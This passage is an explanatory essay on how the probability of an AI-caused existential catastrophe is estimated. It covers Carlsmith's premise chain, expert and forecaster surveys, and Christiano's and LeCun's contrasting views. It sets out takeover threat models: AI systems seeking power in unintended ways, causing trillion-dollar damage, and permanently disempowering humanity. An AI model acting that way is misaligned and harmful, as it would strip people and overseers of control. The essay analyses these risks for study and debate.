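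In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström says the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, and he calls its position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. One problem is that the basic calculation uses only the average length of life. A 96% chance that everyone dies and a 4% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years gives an average of 56 years, which is more than 40. A plan certain to kill 96% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years gives the same average, but hardly anyone would accept it. Bostrom also tries a version in which people are more cautious about gambling with their lives, but it lengthens the recommended delays only somewhat.

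The larger omission is future generations, which Bostrom deliberately leaves for later work. Suppose AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of destroying humanity's future. Waiting about 29 years, until the AI risk is below 1%, would give that future the best chance of surviving. In Bostrom's table, the recommended wait is 2.6 years for the same starting risk and rate of progress. The 0.1% figure is only an illustration, and at 1% a year the best wait would be about eight years.

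A LessWrong comment defending *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* treats the interests of existing people as one voice in a "moral parliament" of ethical views that each have some influence. That seems a reasonable way to use the paper, because existing people have a strong claim to medicine that could save them, but others would also lose if the launch of superintelligence went wrong.

A delay of a few decades would lead to many deaths but would not destroy humanity's potential. An irreversible ban might itself be an existential catastrophe, since Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as one.

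## How likely the catastrophe is judged to be

Someone can find every step towards an existential catastrophe plausible and still think the catastrophe unlikely, because all the steps have to happen. People estimate its probability either by estimating the probability of each step and multiplying, or by asking experts for the overall figure directly. Estimates range from below 0.01% to above 99%.

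### Multiplying the steps

If an argument has six steps and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 50% each it is about 1.6%, and at 95% each about 74%. Two people who differ moderately about each step can therefore reach very different overall estimates. The conclusion doesn't depend on one of the six claims set out at the start, that the change will be fast. If the other five each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

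This multiplication works only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have already come true. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI will be hard to control. If it is hard, each of six steps has an 80% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Taken separately, every step then has a 50% chance, and multiplying those figures gives 1.6%. But the real chance of all six is

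½ × 0.8⁶ + ½ × 0.2⁶ ≈ 13%

which is more than eight times as high. Once the first few steps have happened, AI is probably the kind that is hard to control, so the remaining steps become more likely too. Someone who estimates each step from today's point of view misses this.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first made public in April 2021) applies this method to AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. The table gives his probability that each premise will hold by 2070 if the ones above it do.

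| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Chance that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
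| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Two 40% figures, for the difficulty of building safe systems and for disempowerment, lower Carlsmith's overall estimate the most. On the first, he thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a great deal, and that tests would reveal many problems before release. On disempowerment, he noted that a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that people might well bring the machines back under control after damage on that scale.

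Carlsmith estimated the probability of catastrophe at about 5%, then raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He never claimed much precision. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

The first two premises look much more likely to be true in December 2026 than they did in 2021, since companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives about a 10% chance of catastrophe. Even that is probably too low by Carlsmith's own reasoning, because his estimate of how hard it is to build safe systems allowed for 50 years of progress on the problem. If powerful systems arrive decades early, researchers will have had less time.

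### How a chain can mislead

A long chain of premises can make an estimate artificially low. People hesitate to assign probabilities as high as 98%, so each extra premise tends to lower the estimate by a few more percentage points, whether or not it adds any real doubt. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this check is weak, since he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and was trying to keep his figures consistent.

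A chain also covers only one route to disaster. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) describes several that don't require a machine to seize power. People might leave more decisions to better-informed machines, as a child king relies on advisers. AI might speed up the invention of other devastating technologies, or give a small group the power to impose a future that everyone else would consider a catastrophe. Three independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a combined risk of about 14%. But Grace and Young warn that their arguments often describe the same events in different terms, so their probabilities can't simply be combined this way. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound, but adds only a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises.

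Vivid stories raise people's estimates of how likely an event is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the two countries then to break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break alone. A detailed account of how machines might take over can have the same effect, because each added detail makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to be right.

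Carlsmith felt this doubt about his own argument. It seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he expected visions of the future of this kind to be wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed. He also noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were mostly people who worried about it. Condensing the argument into one dramatic claim would not remove the doubts that laying it out as a chain makes visible.

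### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

The other method is to ask many people for the overall probability. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times, and the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has compared AI experts' estimates with those of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurately predicting events at most a few years ahead. The two organizations' main results measure somewhat different things.

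| When | Who answered | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| June–October 2022 | AI experts and superforecasters | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Medians of 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters |
| 2023 | 22 people chosen because they disagreed | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics |
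| May–June 2026 | AI experts | An AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

For the 2023 survey, the largest of these, Grace, Stewart and colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and put the question in the table to a random subset of them (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

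Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, so critics suspected that worried people were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This makes the result more representative, but it also means many answers came from people who had hardly considered the question.

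Earlier surveys found broadly similar worry. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk "negligible", and most of the rest called it "substantial", according to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Müller and Bostrom's own poll in 2012 and 2013 found a mean probability of 18% for existential catastrophe, assuming human-level AI is built at some point. A 2016 AI Impacts survey found a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes, and a separate survey in 2019 found 2% for extinction, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

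The 2022 figures come from a Forecasting Research Institute tournament described in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The 169 participants argued for months, and the institute rewarded them for persuading others as well as for accuracy, but the experts' and superforecasters' estimates still differed widely at the end. The institute tried again to narrow the disagreement with a smaller group. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried participants still put the risk more than 150 times as high as the sceptics did.

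Superforecasters have the better record on short-term questions, but in this tournament they did badly on AI. They gave AI only about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while the AI experts gave it about 9%. A more worried group did better over a shorter period. In a 2025 survey that Epoch AI examines in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad results, and their median forecasts for tests of AI research skill were mostly accurate. These results are a reason to give sceptical superforecasters less weight on the pace of AI, but forecasters who are right about how fast AI improves may still be wrong about what it will do.

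The newest expert figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and the experts' estimate for 2100 is five times as high. They also attribute about two-thirds of all the risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI in the rapid scenario, compared with about 30% in the slow one. However, the question counted only deaths, so it would include a pandemic that killed a billion people without ending civilisation, but not a world in which machines took control and kept everyone alive.

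### A coin flip or less than one in ten thousand

Christiano, who expected AI to progress smoothly, now thinks it may soon become uncontrollable. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of a high risk that AI would take over within three years. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he meant that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and even the American president would have no more chance of stopping them than an ordinary person has of stopping the US military. Christiano considers the chance of this happening within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes that governments will slow it down.

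A week later, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk for the next year alone was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, he must think that a superintelligence built at full speed would have well over a 30% chance of taking control.

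Christiano, who once led AI safety work for the US government, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that the reasons for his estimate included the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Those results are strong evidence that superintelligence could come soon, but much weaker evidence that it would take over, which depends on the machines' goals and on what people let them do.

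At the other extreme, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%. In a 2024 podcast interview, LeCun argued that AI would improve gradually and that breakthroughs would spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He also expected everyone to have an AI assistant that would block manipulation by other AIs, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Pinker restated his doubts in an open letter in autumn 2026. Alexander (2026) replied angrily in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, calling Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. Richards and his co-authors call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" without giving a number.

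The small gap between the leading companies' public models is consistent with LeCun's point about breakthroughs. But if dangerous abilities spread quickly, careless developers will get them too. LeCun's confidence also depends on defensive systems working well enough every time a failure would be permanent.

Lists of such estimates make them look more comparable than they are. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, lists Christiano at 46%, which was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. At the time, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, and has also put the existential threat at more than 50%. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues,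 2025) quotes both figures.

### Why experts disagree

*Why They Disagree* (2026), first posted in December 2025, suggests that differing values do not explain why people give such different estimates. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used AI models to break down arguments that guests had made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. They sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, values and causal claims. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for where each pair diverged.

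Claims about causes accounted for 40% of the underlying disagreements, forecasts for 26%, and values for only 11%. Present-day facts accounted for 19%, although they made up almost 39% of the premises. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

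Podcast guests often leave their values unstated, so the AI models had to infer many of them and may have missed some conflicts. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. The 2023 collaboration between worried experts and sceptics, who had months to make their unstated values explicit, also found that the two groups disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

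Even people who take the risk seriously disagree about which part of the argument is weakest. Ngo is least sure of one of his four premises, that the AIs will be agents with large-scale goals. Carlsmith gave 80% to the claim that people would have strong incentives to build planning agents, and gave his lowest probabilities to the claims that making them safe would be difficult and that they would be able to disempower everyone. So settling one question would not strengthen or refute the case for someone who had read both. AI agents have since become widespread, which answers part of Ngo's doubt, but an agent that works for hours on an assigned task doesn't necessarily have large-scale goals.

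If the disagreement is mostly about forecasts, events should eventually narrow it. But the most important forecast is whether people could recover from losing control, and nobody can test that safely.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

An AI takeover can happen at most once, so nobody can test a 10% estimate of its probability the way weather forecasts are tested, which is by taking hundreds of days with a 10% forecast of rain and checking whether it rained on about a tenth of them. There is also no record of earlier civilisations that built superintelligence. Grace and Young know of no group of experts that has shown skill at predicting speculative events more than five years ahead.

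Small changes in a question's wording also affect the estimates a great deal. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the chance that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and others for the chance that human inability to control AI would cause it. The median was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second. But losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Naming a cause may have made the danger easier to picture, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

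A different format can change the answer far more. Karger and colleagues (2023) first showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then had them answer in the form "1 in X". These people gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that researchers have observed this effect only once, and that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. That seems right for AI researchers, but the experiment is a reason not to treat a small percentage as a measurement.

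Readers can also misunderstand a question after experts have answered it. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would later choose a certain description of AI progress, but first presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of that kind of progress. It had to reword the result because critics noticed the discrepancy.

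The choice of respondents can matter as much as the question. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% beforehand, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI researchers had given a mean of 16.2% on a closely similar question, but people who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, attendees of conferences the two had organised gave means of 18% and 24% for existential catastrophe, compared with 8% among the world's most cited AI authors and 6% among members of a Greek AI association.

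*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to the AI Impacts question. These models learned from text in which people discuss this risk, so agreement between their answers and those of human experts adds little independent evidence.

The surveys refute the claim that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously, which AI Impacts gives as one of its reasons for running them. They also make it hard to justify near-certainty in either direction, but they can't establish whether the right figure is 2% or 20%.

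### Whether a small chance is enough

Many people argue that society should act even if the chance of catastrophe is low, because so much is at stake. Ngo borrows an analogy from Russell. If people received a message from space that aliens would land within the next century, they could doubt that it was genuine, or that the aliens were hostile, and still agree that preparing deserved a lot of effort.

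Richards and his co-authors compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs any earthly cost. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the argument would justify giving up everything else in life. It would also justify equal devotion to any invented threat of infinite loss. Richards and his co-authors think that treating extinction by AI as a global priority makes a similar mistake and takes attention and money away from addressing harms that are already happening, such as surveillance and biased decisions. They add that AI researchers who really believed in the danger would want to stop all AI research.

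Those who favour action reply that their case needs neither an infinite loss nor a tiny probability. If AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths among people alive today would be 400 million. At the sceptics' figure of 0.12%, it would be nearly 10 million. Governments already pay to find dangerous asteroids, although Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million. LeCun's upper limit for AI, 0.01%, is a hundred times as high.

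Researchers' behaviour is also poor evidence of what they believe about the risk. A company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead. Christiano, for example, has joined OpenAI's board while arguing that AI companies should stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft.

The expected number of deaths doesn't show which actions would help. A safety programme that costs a billion dollars and lowers the risk from 5% to 4.9% would save 8 million lives on average, at $125 each. A decades-long ban might lower the risk further, but people would die of diseases that AI could have cured, and the ban might fail if some countries ignored it. Each measure needs its own evidence that the reduction in risk outweighs the money spent and any lives lost.

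The comparison with Pascal is fair when someone concedes that the chance of catastrophe is tiny and relies on the vast number of people who might live in the future. If the estimate were one in a billion, its margin of error would be far larger than the estimate itself, and nobody could tell whether a given policy made things better or worse. Ngo warns against claiming that AI safety should be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe is much less than 1%. He writes that most people in the field think the chance is far higher, and that if it were that low, their basic ideas about the problem would probably be so confused that they should sort those out first.
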